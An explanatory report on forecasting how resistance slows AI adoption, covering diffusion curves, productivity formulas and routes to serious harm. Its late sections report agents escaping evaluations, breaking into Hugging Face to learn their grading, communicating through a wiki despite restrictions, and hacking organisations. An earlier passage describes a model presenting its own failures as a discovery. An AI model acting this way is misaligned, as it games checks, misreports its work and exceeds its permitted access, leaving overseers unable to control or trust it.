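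The comparison between AI and computer adoption at work has changed with newer data. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* describes generative AI as spreading as rapidly as personal computers did in the 1980s. The August 2026 update to the Harvard University tracker finds that AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time computers took. On logistic curves with the same starting share and ceiling, that means AI's growth rate, r, is three times as high. If r is 0.5 for AI, it was about 0.17 for computers, which would have needed some 16 years to go from 7% to 50%.

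AI has spread faster than earlier technologies partly because people use it on computers and internet connections that earlier users had to buy first. This lead is good evidence that people took up chatbots quickly, but weaker evidence about the kind of reorganisation that made computers profitable.

### Why Copilot's seats give the wrong speed

Microsoft's sales suggest a much faster curve than any survey does. Paid Copilot seats went from 15 million to 30 million in the first half of 2026, or from 3.3% to 6.7% of its business users. With K = 0.9, the speed is:

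[ln(0.067/0.833) − ln(0.033/0.867)] / 0.5 ≈ 1.5 a year

At that rate, half of Microsoft's business users would have a seat by the middle of 2028. But very large orders make the speed vary, from 1.2 in the first three months of the period to 1.7 in the next three. A logistic curve has a constant speed, r, and if adoption spreads by people copying their colleagues, it should not speed up because two consultancies signed large contracts.

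The ceiling on weekly use is a bigger problem. Suppose seats reach 90% of users and, as in Microsoft's trial, 37% of the people who have one use it in a given week. Weekly use then levels off at 33% and never reaches the 50% target, however quickly the seats sell. Seats and weekly users can grow at the same rate for years before the difference in their ceilings shows.

### Adding up the delays

Organisations do many things at once, so their delays overlap. Suppose a firm needs six months for a security review and three to connect its files, which it can't start until the review is over. Training takes four months and the contract takes five, and both can run alongside the review. The firm is ready after nine months, but a forecaster who asked how long each obstacle takes and added the answers would predict 18. Shortening the review by two months would make the firm ready two months sooner,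 while halving the training time would make no difference.

A lower ceiling and a lower speed have the opposite relationship, because together they add more time than the sum of their separate effects. In the first table, refusal alone adds 0.9 years and slowness alone adds 2.7, which sum to 3.6. Applied to the same curve, they add 4.6, because slow growth also prolongs the stretch near the ceiling. A forecaster can avoid both mistakes by working out one value of K and one of r that reflect all the effects, then using the formula once.

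### Ceilings that move

People who refuse AI now may not refuse it in 2030. Treating all of the Italian survey's deliberate non-users, about 16% of adults, as permanent refusers lowers the adoption ceiling from 0.9 to 0.74. This delays 50% adoption by about four months and 70% adoption by 1.4 years. Counting only the 5% who ruled out chatbots for good shortens those delays to about one month and about three months.

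Older Americans show how quickly a reluctant group can change. Pew Research Center found that the share of people aged 65 and over who had used ChatGPT rose from 10% in 2025 to 19% in 2026, though some of the rise may come from a change in the question's wording.

A ceiling can also rise as related technologies improve. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, model a technology that grows logistically towards such a rising limit. Growth can then stall and start again. They apply the idea to performance and demand, but it works for users as well. With K = 0.45 and r = 1, adoption never reaches 50% if the ceiling is fixed. If the ceiling rises by ten points a year as the assistant gets better, adoption reaches 50% after 3.2 years.

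Forecasters can't reliably estimate the ceiling from early data. Three evenly spaced readings determine a logistic curve exactly. The three August figures for overall use in the surveys by Bick and colleagues (44.6%, 54.6% and 60.8%) give a ceiling of 67% and an r of 0.8. The ceiling would be 61% if the last reading had been two points lower, 79% if it had been two points higher, and 92% if it had been three points higher.

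Survey readings do move by that much. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 40.7% of workers in this survey used generative AI for work in November 2025 and 45.2% did in May 2026. In August the figure was 40.5%. Someone fitting a curve in May would have seen healthy growth, but by August would have seen none since the previous autumn. A fall of nearly five points in three months is large for a survey with several thousand respondents, so workers may really have used it less over the summer, and the logistic curve can't represent a decline.

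The national figure also combines age groups at different stages of adoption. Fitting an adoption curve to Pew's readings for 2024 to 2026 gives a ceiling of 60% for all adults, 62% for those under 30 and 82% for those aged 30 to 49. It gives no ceiling for older groups, because their use is still growing at an increasing rate. For the 60% estimate to hold, use among the older groups would have to stop growing soon, and it shows no sign of stopping.

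Adoption ceilings differ between countries for reasons unrelated to people's attitudes. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) find that office and knowledge work accounts for 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. Their index of how much of a country's work AI could help with runs from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. A rise of 0.1 in the index is associated with an adoption rate 19 percentage points higher. A forecaster who applied the ceiling for American offices, K = 0.9, to the whole of India would greatly overestimate resistance there.

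### Resistance or a product that falls short

A low r may mean that people dislike AI, or that AI can't yet do their work. Usage data look the same in both cases, but the forecasts differ because a better model removes the capability obstacle and may not reduce the dislike.

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the October 2026 round met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet. The paper counts that as a failed task, because an employee would have to redo such work. In one experiment, a model set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the systems it was testing. Rejecting that output would be part of a manager's job.

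Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a second round in November, in which none of six models met the staff standard. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 82%. If Epoch graded both rounds alike, the top score rose 17 points between reports published three weeks apart. Epoch has already given AI part of one job, making basic charts, because a model could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Resistance to AI evidently wasn't why staff had been making those charts themselves.

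Epoch's standard is high, and a draft that falls short of it can still save a worker time. The Remote Labor Index instead measures how often AI completes freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and web apps, well enough that a paying client would accept the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that this share rose from 2.5% to 15.8% by July 2026. AI still fails at most of these projects, but the low success rate that gave people good reason to give up on it at 2.5% is becoming a weaker reason as the share rises.

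Evidence from businesses also suggests that quality matters a lot. Appel and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that firms building on its models were not very sensitive to price, and that the models' capabilities seemed to matter more. Anthropic benefits from that conclusion, and its data leave out every firm that decided not to buy.

Product quality can't explain all the differences in adoption, because people with the same work and tools behave differently. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that in 80% of occupations at least one in five workers used generative AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half did. Scores for how much AI can help with each job explained only about half of the variation in use between workers. Resistance could explain some of the rest, but differences in skill, permission and luck also contribute.

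A firm can better estimate how many non-users are resisting the assistant by testing it on their work. Suppose 100 employees don't use it, and its output meets the firm's standard on the main tasks of 40 of them. Then at most 40 are resisting a tool that would serve them, because it isn't good enough for the other 60. If an update raises the 40 to 70, and 24 of the 30 newly served employees start using the assistant within a few months, those 24 had stayed away because of its quality. Their earlier non-use was no reason to lower an estimate of the adoption ceiling.

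The remaining quantity is s, the share of the slowness that resistance causes. The observed speed, r, already includes the effect of resistance, so without resistance the speed would be r/(1 − s), and the delay it causes is s × T. An experiment can estimate s. If weekly use grows at 0.4 a year in ordinary teams and at 0.5 in randomly chosen teams where the firm has dealt with staff's objections and sped up approvals, s is 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 20%.

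Nobody has run that experiment on a large scale, so s is a matter of judgement. A value of 10% roughly fits if only deliberate refusal counts, and 40% if slow approvals and budgets are a big part of the problem. Over that range, resistance delays the rise of weekly use at work from 35% to 50% by two to eight months. On the ten-year path, it delays daily use from reaching 50% by one to four years.

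## Adjusting forecasts of economic impact

A delay in adoption costs the economy more if AI would have added a lot to output. Economists often estimate that addition by multiplying a few percentages, including the share of suitable work on which firms will use AI. This share goes by several names, and a forecaster has to find it before adjusting it for resistance.

### Where adoption enters the formula

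The best-known calculation is by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He forecasts total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. The MIT Stone Center, in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, sets out his inputs:

20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% ≈ 0.66% over ten years

AI affects tasks that account for 20% of GDP, firms can profitably automate 23% of those tasks, and automation makes them 27% cheaper on average. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the tasks' value. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, GDP rises by 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade, which is more than the rise in productivity.

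Acemoglu took the 20% from a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, and the 23% from a 2024 study of computer vision. The 2024 study estimated what share of the visual tasks AI could eventually do would be profitable to automate within ten years. A factory has to buy a new system to inspect its products with cameras, but a firm that gets an AI assistant bundled with Word has already paid for it. The 23% may therefore be too low for bundled AI.

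The 23% also depends on the forecast's assumption, in effect, that firms will automate every profitable task within the decade and that resistance will stop none of them. If objections and slow approvals prevented a tenth of that automation, the gain would fall from 0.66% to about 0.6%, a difference too small to detect in national statistics.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used larger inputs in the same formula in 2024 and got a gain ten times as big. In 2026, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, one of whom works for Anthropic, published three scenarios for the six years to 2030. They made the adoption input explicit and called it the "diffusion share". They measured the cost saving as a logarithm, so 0.30 means costs fall by 26%.

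| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy that AI affects | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work on which firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Productivity gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
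| Years | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Adoption accounts for only part of the disagreement. Acemoglu's forecast would rise to 1.4% if his adoption rate were Aghion and Bunel's 50% instead of 23%. If firms automated all the exposed tasks, it would be 2.9%, still less than half of 6.8%. Most of the gap comes from how much of the economy AI affects and how much money it saves there. Similarly, if the extreme scenario used the modest scenario's diffusion share of 20%, its gain would still be about 4.8%, nearly seven times the modest scenario's gain.

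The usage surveys can't supply the diffusion share directly. Suppose 35% of workers use AI for work each week, and each of them uses it on a fifth of the tasks it could help with. If those workers do a typical share of such tasks, the diffusion share is 7%:

0.35 × 0.2 = 7%

A forecaster who used the 35% in the formula would overstate the gain fivefold. The figure for individual workers also doesn't measure how many tasks a firm has assigned to agents that work unattended.

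### Acemoglu's later remarks

Acemoglu made his estimates before AI agents could do much. According to MIT News, he has since told The Washington Post that AI accelerated in late 2025 and early 2026, and that agents are "certainly much better" at coding and other simple cognitive tasks.

Acemoglu still expects the economic effects to come slowly. In April 2026, The Logic reported his view that any huge productivity boom will take longer than the technology industry expects. In a July essay, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he estimated that AI could fully take over less than 5% of work in the next ten years. The first two inputs to his 2024 forecast multiply to 4.6%, so that part of his forecast has hardly changed.

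Agents can improve while adoption stays slow, because capability and adoption are separate inputs to the forecast. If agents double both the share of the economy that AI affects and the cost saving, but firms still automate only 23% of the exposed tasks, Acemoglu's estimated gain rises fourfold, to 2.7%. An extra ten percentage points of adoption would then add 1.2% to output instead of 0.3%, so the same amount of resistance would reduce output by four times as much.

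Switching costs, such as the cost of integration, reduce the saving from AI, while refusal reduces the adoption share. A forecaster should deduct each from only that input. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that a firm can automate widely and still gain little if integration costs use up the savings. If integration takes a third of the saving, the 27% becomes 18% and the ten-year gain falls from 0.66% to 0.44%, even if every firm adopts.

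### Delays and ceilings in terms of output

Suppose AI would eventually raise output by 5%, and resistance makes the whole gain arrive two years late. The economy loses 5% of a year's output twice, or 10% in total, which is about five weeks of production. After that it loses nothing. If resistance instead cuts the adoption ceiling from 90% to 60%, and the gain is proportional to adoption, the 5% shrinks for good:

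5% × 60 ÷ 90 ≈ 3.3%

The economy then loses 1.7% of output every year. The table shows a simplified comparison in which the gain would otherwise have arrived all at once.

| Years since the gain was due | Total lost to a two-year delay | Total lost to the lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% of a year's output | 3.3% |
| 6 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 17% |
| 20 | 10% | 33% |

For a forecast of the next few years, the delay matters more. A government planning its pension system should worry more about the ceiling.

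The delay stops reducing output only if the gain from AI levels off. If AI keeps adding one percentage point to annual growth, an economy two years behind stays about 2% poorer. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, productivity grows by an extra 2.1 percentage points a year, so a two-year delay would leave the economy more than 4% behind until the extra growth slowed.

A delay and a lower ceiling can have the same effect on a ten-year forecast. Suppose the 5% gain would build up evenly over ten years. Starting two years late would reduce the gain in year 10 to 4%, and so would lowering the ceiling from 90% to 72%. By year 12, the delayed economy would reach 5%, while the economy with the lower ceiling would still be at 4%.

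Resistance delayed the rise in weekly use by two to eight months and the rise in daily use by one to four years, as estimated from the adoption curve. The substantial scenario gains about half a percentage point a year, so its forecast of 3.1% by 2030 would fall to between 2.8% and 3.0% if the gains depend on ordinary use, or to between 1.0% and 2.6% if they depend on people and firms relying on AI.

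These subtractions are right only if the original forecast ignored resistance. A forecaster who chooses a diffusion share of 40% is already assuming that some offices are unenthusiastic, so the 3.1% probably includes some of the delay. Forecasters who don't know how much should give the figures before and after the subtraction as a range.

### Who sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the "AI as Normal Technology" framework, argue that organisations set the pace of AI deployment, since a new model doesn't by itself change how a hospital or an insurer works. In his July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework but made a large exception for anything that breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Even then, he argued,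 no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls this camp "the patient" and also includes Acemoglu in it. Its members expect AI to need more than ten years to do many work tasks reliably. Carnegie lists four reasons: AI is brittle, doesn't learn enough from context, fails on unusual cases and meets friction inside organisations. The first three are limits of the models, so if models became reliable next year, friction alone would have to explain the rest of the expected delay.

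Acemoglu's favourite cautionary example is speech recognition. Dragon NaturallySpeaking recognised 95% of words correctly in 1997, yet consumers got little from it for the next twenty years. Huxiu attributes this to company takeovers, poor market fit and compatibility problems. None of these is user resistance, so the case is an example of a long delay, but not of one caused by people disliking the product.

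Others, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Korinek, disagree. According to Carnegie, they expect reliable AI within five to ten years because they think investment, agents and automated research will accelerate progress. People who expect fast change have two good replies to the argument about organisations.

Partial automation makes automating the rest more attractive. In the model of AT&T's telephone exchanges, a unit of output cost 0.85 by hand, 0.90 half automated and 0.65 fully automated. A firm starting from nothing saves 0.20 by automating everything, while a firm that is already halfway saves 0.25 by finishing. The same mismatch that discourages firms from starting gives those already halfway a reason to finish. Adoption in such an industry could look stuck for years and then finish quickly, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the slow period would badly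 underestimate its later speed.

The other reply is that slow firms don't have to change if faster ones replace them. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger and more productive firms, which is consistent with this, although productive firms may simply be better at adopting any technology. How long replacement takes depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose firms that rely on AI have 10% of an industry's sales, and their sales grow 15% a year faster than everyone else's. They would take almost 16 years to reach half the market, or a little over eight with an advantage of 30% a year. Competition can therefore overcome organisational inertia where AI makes a firm much cheaper or better and customers can easily leave. It works poorly for a state school or the only hospital in a town.

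In surveys, AI researchers have forecast a long gap between AI capability and full deployment. In the largest survey, from 2023, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) explains that automating all labour also requires economic deployment. The median dates a year earlier were 2060 and 2164, a gap 35 years longer. The 69 years is not a measured lag, since rewording the same question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, and the respondents had not seen the AI agents of 2026.

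### The evidence on productivity so far

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. This is roughly what one would expect, since the executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a working week. If their staff use it as much, and it makes that time a quarter more productive, the firm's productivity rises by less than 1%, which is easy to miss among three years of other changes.

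The same executives expect much larger gains soon, forecasting that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is nearly half a point a year, close to the substantial scenario. They presumably know how keen their staff are to use AI, so their forecast already includes the resistance they expect. But they may be too hopeful, because *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports that companies are spending billions on access to AI tools and that most haven't worked out what to do next.

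AI's effect should appear first in software, because coding tools have improved so much. Yet even if nobody resists AI, much faster coding can lead to a far smaller rise in finished software.

Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. The time per release falls to 77% of what it was:

0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.77

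A team can then ship 30% more in the same time. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas describes the same limit for a developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for reviews, attend meetings and coordinate with colleagues.

The other work can also get slower. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million records of code changes, tasks and calendar events from 718 firms to compare firms that had just adopted AI tools with those that hadn't yet. Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but output and employment changed less. With agents, code review took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In release figures, a reviewer who sends back an agent's code may look like someone resisting AI, but some of that caution prevents expensive mistakes.

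Firms could relieve such bottlenecks by reorganising. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) describes a simulation, based on a study of bank employees, in which moving workers between tasks raised total output by more than 7%. But many companies aren't ready to reorganise. In business surveys AEI collected, managers blamed slow adoption on poor data, disconnected computer systems, organisational change and the difficulty of measuring results.

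National statistics are harder to interpret. American productivity growth averaged 1.1% a year in the 2010s, and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a bet on whether it will reach 1.8% a year in the 2020s. Brynjolfsson expects that it will, and Gordon doubts it. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, geekway describes the bet and gives the opinion that AI has begun to raise productivity growth and will raise it further.

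In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had a small effect on national productivity, and that the recent pickup in growth probably comes from things that happened before generative AI spread. They completed most of the analysis in June, when most firms used AI lightly or not at all. If they are right, Brynjolfsson could win his bet without AI having contributed much.

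Hours of AI use give a rough upper limit on its contribution to productivity growth. If AI's share of working time rises by 1.5 percentage points in a year, and it makes that time 25% more productive, productivity grows by about an extra 0.4 points. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* uses a similar calculation to give a range of 0.25 to 0.5 points for the past year, which it calls "almost certainly too generous". The calculation assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use, but some of them spend it correcting poor AI output.

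Acemoglu forecasts that AI will add only 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth, far less than that growth normally varies from one year to the next. Even an extra half a point would take several years to detect. Current statistics therefore can't show how much resistance is reducing output. Chen and Stratton's data are better evidence because they follow the same firms before and after adoption.

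### What fast adoption costs

Forecasts that count only output show every delay in AI adoption as a loss, even when the delay prevents layoffs. Suppose AI makes 150 jobs at a firm unnecessary, and 30 people retire or leave each year anyway. If the firm takes five years to adopt AI, it can cut those jobs by not replacing people who leave, without laying anyone off. If it adopts AI within one year, it lays off 120 people.

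Suppose each of them earns $10,000 a year less for the next ten years because the new job doesn't use their old skills. Together they lose $12 million, and the losses continue long after the firm has finished adopting AI. A forecast of the firm's productivity alone would show the one-year path as clearly better.

Delay helps these workers only if the firm uses the time. If a firm argues about AI for four years while replacing everyone who leaves, then cuts all 150 jobs in a year, it will still lay off 120 people, only later. Announcing plans early and training people for other work may do less harm, even if the firm moves faster.

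In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives forecast that AI will cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Executives also expect productivity to rise by 1.4% but output by only 0.8%, so about half of the productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. Ordinary turnover could absorb an average cut this small at most firms, but a few firms could still have large layoffs. Employees will have a new reason to resist AI if they learn that their managers' forecast was more accurate.

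Acemoglu would rather change the kind of AI that is deployed than the speed of deployment. He told Fortune that the larger gains come from AI that lets people do things they couldn't do before, giving the example of podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. AI of this kind creates jobs and gives staff less to fear, so it may meet less resistance.

People find out what AI is good for by using it, so slower adoption also slows the discovery of new uses, an effect that is hard to put in a formula. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, raises this objection to fellow economist Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe domains, which is a response to AI agents misbehaving and not to layoffs. Gans thinks that most of today's uses would not exist if governments had taken that approach from the start. In a growth forecast, permanent restrictions of this kind would reduce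 the eventual gain from AI, while restrictions lifted after testing would only delay it.

### Finding the adoption assumption in a forecast

Most forecasts don't label their assumption about adoption, but these checks usually reveal it and take a few minutes if the inputs are public.

1. Look for an input with a name such as "profitable to automate", "diffusion", "uptake" or "realised gains". If there isn't one, the forecast assumes that everybody adopts.
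2. Check what the percentage is a share of. Firms, workers, working hours and tasks give very different numbers, and only the last two fit a formula that multiplies by a cost saving.
3. Find out where the number came from. A figure based on past usage or managers' expectations already includes some resistance. A figure based on what AI can do, or on what would be profitable, does not, and needs a correction.
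4. Note the final year and ask whether adoption is still rising then. If it is, resistance probably shows up as a delay, and a later forecast will recover the loss. If adoption has levelled off, look for the reason behind the ceiling.
5. Convert the gain into an annual rate before comparing forecasts. Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% over ten years is about 0.7 points a year, while the 3.1% of Korinek and colleagues over six years is about 0.5, so they are closer than they look.
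6. Put one forecast's adoption figure into the other and recalculate. If the two still disagree widely, as Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's do, the dispute is mainly about AI's abilities and better adoption data won't settle it.
7. See whether the forecast counts saved time as output, and whether it deducts the cost of integration, reorganisation and lost earnings. An adoption figure can be exactly right and still give a gain that is far too large.

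## Adjusting forecasts of safety-relevant deployment

Economic forecasts need to account for how much work resistance keeps away from AI, but for safety forecasts it matters much more which uses resistance slows. Safety-relevant deployment means uses of AI that change the risk of serious harm, such as AI doing AI research or agents with access to important systems. If a million office workers ignore the assistant in Word, output falls slightly and the risk of a catastrophe hardly changes. One electricity company that refuses to let an agent run its control room may reduce that risk more than all those workers do.

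A forecaster therefore can't apply the two-to-eight-month delay in weekly use to every risk. It is better to list the ways AI use could lead to serious harm and estimate the effect of resistance on each.

### Five routes to serious harm

The delays in the table are judgements informed by the earlier estimate that resistance delays daily use at work by one to four years.

| Route | How far resistance slows it | Main reason |
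|---|---|---|
| AI research inside laboratories | Hardly at all | The developers are the users, so no customer has to agree |
| Agents with access to company systems | Months to a few years | Each firm has to approve the access |
| Critical services and public decisions | Years for decisions, months for paperwork | Mistakes are costly, and regulators and professionals can refuse |
| Misuse by people who seek the tools out | Not at all | Criminals want the tools |
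| Mass reliance by consumers | Perhaps one to four years | Vendors supply the AI at once, but habits change slowly |

AI companies use their best models before anyone else does. Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced future systems to run first inside the companies that build them, and think competition may lead those companies to offer less to outsiders. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it was adding to its codebase by May 2026. Before February 2025, their share was in the low single digits. Taking 3% as the starting share and 100% as the ceiling, the logistic formula gives:

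[ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.03/0.97)] / 1.25 ≈ 3.9 a year

Weekly use of AI by American workers grew at about 0.4 a year, a tenth of the rate at which code output grew at Anthropic. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts people and the other counts code. Anthropic also says that its engineers' eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human review of code has become a bottleneck at the company, but that would be true even without customer resistance to AI.

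Laboratories also give AI unusually wide access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that systems used internally often have fewer safeguards than the public versions. Some internal systems can change experimental code or start training runs. The fastest-adopted uses therefore include some of the riskiest.

Agents are also spreading through ordinary firms, though it is hard to say how fast. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that "tens of thousands of companies" had registered nearly 40 million agents with Agent 365, its tool for managing them, two months after it became available. If that means 20,000 to 90,000 companies, the average is between about 440 and 2,000 agents each. Such numbers are believable for a large firm, since Levi Strauss is bringing more than 1,000 agents onto a single platform.

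The count does not show how many of these agents do any work, what files they can open or how much they do without approval. A firm that registers 1,000 existing agents adds 1,000 to the total without deploying anything new, so the change over the two months is weak evidence of how fast deployment is growing. The total also excludes unregistered agents that staff set up.

Even an exact count of the agents in use would be a poor measure of risk. Suppose a firm has 1,000 agents, of which 900 answer questions about the staff handbook, 90 read customer records and 10 can send payments. If staff ignore half of the handbook agents, the number in use falls by 450 but the risk barely changes. If the finance director blocks the 10 payment agents, the number falls by only 10 but the most dangerous access is gone. A slow security review can therefore reduce risk more than widespread dislike of AI among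 staff.

Vendors are making it easier to give agents access to business software. Microsoft now lets agents perform more than 650,000 actions in Dynamics 365, its software for sales, finance and other business functions, under the same permissions and audit trails as human users. Even a firm that bans agents will run software they helped to write, because one in three pull requests on GitHub, the main site where programmers share and review code, now involves an agent.

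Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They had compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, for example in criminal justice and child protection, and most relied on decades-old techniques. They also describe how Epic, a hospital records company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been using the doctor's own diagnosis.

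But AI can enter the same institutions quickly when it is used for paperwork. England's health service is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff after a trial in which, according to Microsoft, it saved participants an average of 43 minutes a day. An assistant that summarises a patient's history can influence treatment if a doctor stops checking the summary. A forecast that counts only tools approved for making decisions would miss this influence.

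Resistance to bundled AI tools such as Copilot does nothing to stop people who seek AI out to cause harm, such as a cyberattack. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls fast. A capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years.

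Defenders' reluctance to use AI can help attackers. In the first weeks of an Anthropic project called Glasswing, an AI model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, and the company says that defence is now limited by how fast flaws are repaired rather than how fast they are found. If a firm takes 30 days to approve and install a security update, and attackers need 20 days to exploit the flaw, the firm is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days and the firm still takes 30, it is exposed for 25.

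The estimate of one to four years for mass reliance by consumers comes from surveys of workers. Consumers may be quicker, since they don't need anyone's approval to use AI at home.

### Does resistance buy safety?

People who worry about AI sometimes welcome resistance to it, on the grounds that a slower spread is a safer one. The argument has three premises:

1. Resistance slows deployment.
2. Risk grows with deployment.
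3. People use the time gained to reduce the risk.

Resistance slows deployment only on some routes. How much that matters depends on where a forecaster thinks the risk lies. The next table compares two hypothetical forecasters who agree on every delay but disagree about the sources of risk.

| Route | Delay from resistance | Ana's share of total risk | Ben's share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
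| AI research inside laboratories | None | 45% | 10% |
| Agents with access to company systems | 1 year | 15% | 30% |
| Critical services and public decisions | 2 years | 5% | 25% |
| Misuse | None | 25% | 10% |
| Mass reliance | 2 years | 10% | 25% |
| Share of risk that resistance delays | | 30% | 80% |

Ana's average delay is about five months and Ben's is about 16. These averages are misleading because 70% of the risk that worries Ana is not delayed at all. To resolve their disagreement, they would have to settle whether serious harm is more likely to start in a laboratory or in the wider world, and better data on Copilot would not answer that question.

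### What the incidents of 2026 showed

Narayanan and Kapoor originally agreed with Ben. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they described AI's benefits and risks as arising mainly from deployment rather than development. If so, anything that slowed deployment would also make the risks arise more slowly.

No customer could have prevented the serious incidents of July to September 2026 by declining to use a product, because the agents involved were taking tests. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was graded. Others attacked a software repository or used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported a similar disclosure from Anthropic at the end of July.

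Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, accept that they paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and evaluation, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still think the incidents were mainly a failure of security, and that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

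Amodei (2026) draws a more alarming conclusion in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Although nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is not a measurement, and he heads a company whose own models had been involved in such incidents.

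A few incidents can't show that testing is always the more dangerous stage. Companies test new models in hacking exercises because they expect trouble there. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That total can include both trivial and serious breaches, so a breakdown by severity and origin would be more useful for this question.

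Deployment can also make an escape from a laboratory worse. Suppose a swarm breaks out and reaches 1,000 firms. If 50 of them let agents make payments, the swarm may be able to steal from those firms by taking over their agents. If 500 do, it has ten times as many opportunities. Firms that limit what agents can do therefore reduce the damage even when the first failure happens in a test.

### When a delay does not carry through

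A delay at one stage of AI development may have little effect on the date of a harm. For example, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling that delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

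On 1 December, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is 5 to 7% of the six-week pause, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The company's other research continues during the pause. Staff presumably keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so the delayed training run starts with those improvements.

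A shorter delay at a different stage of development would postpone automation by much more. Anthropic is also trying out a wait of 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. If it did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland estimates, the full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The delays accumulate because the wait applies to every new model, while the pause in pretraining happens once. These estimates are all medians of wide ranges, and the group wants a far longer slowdown.

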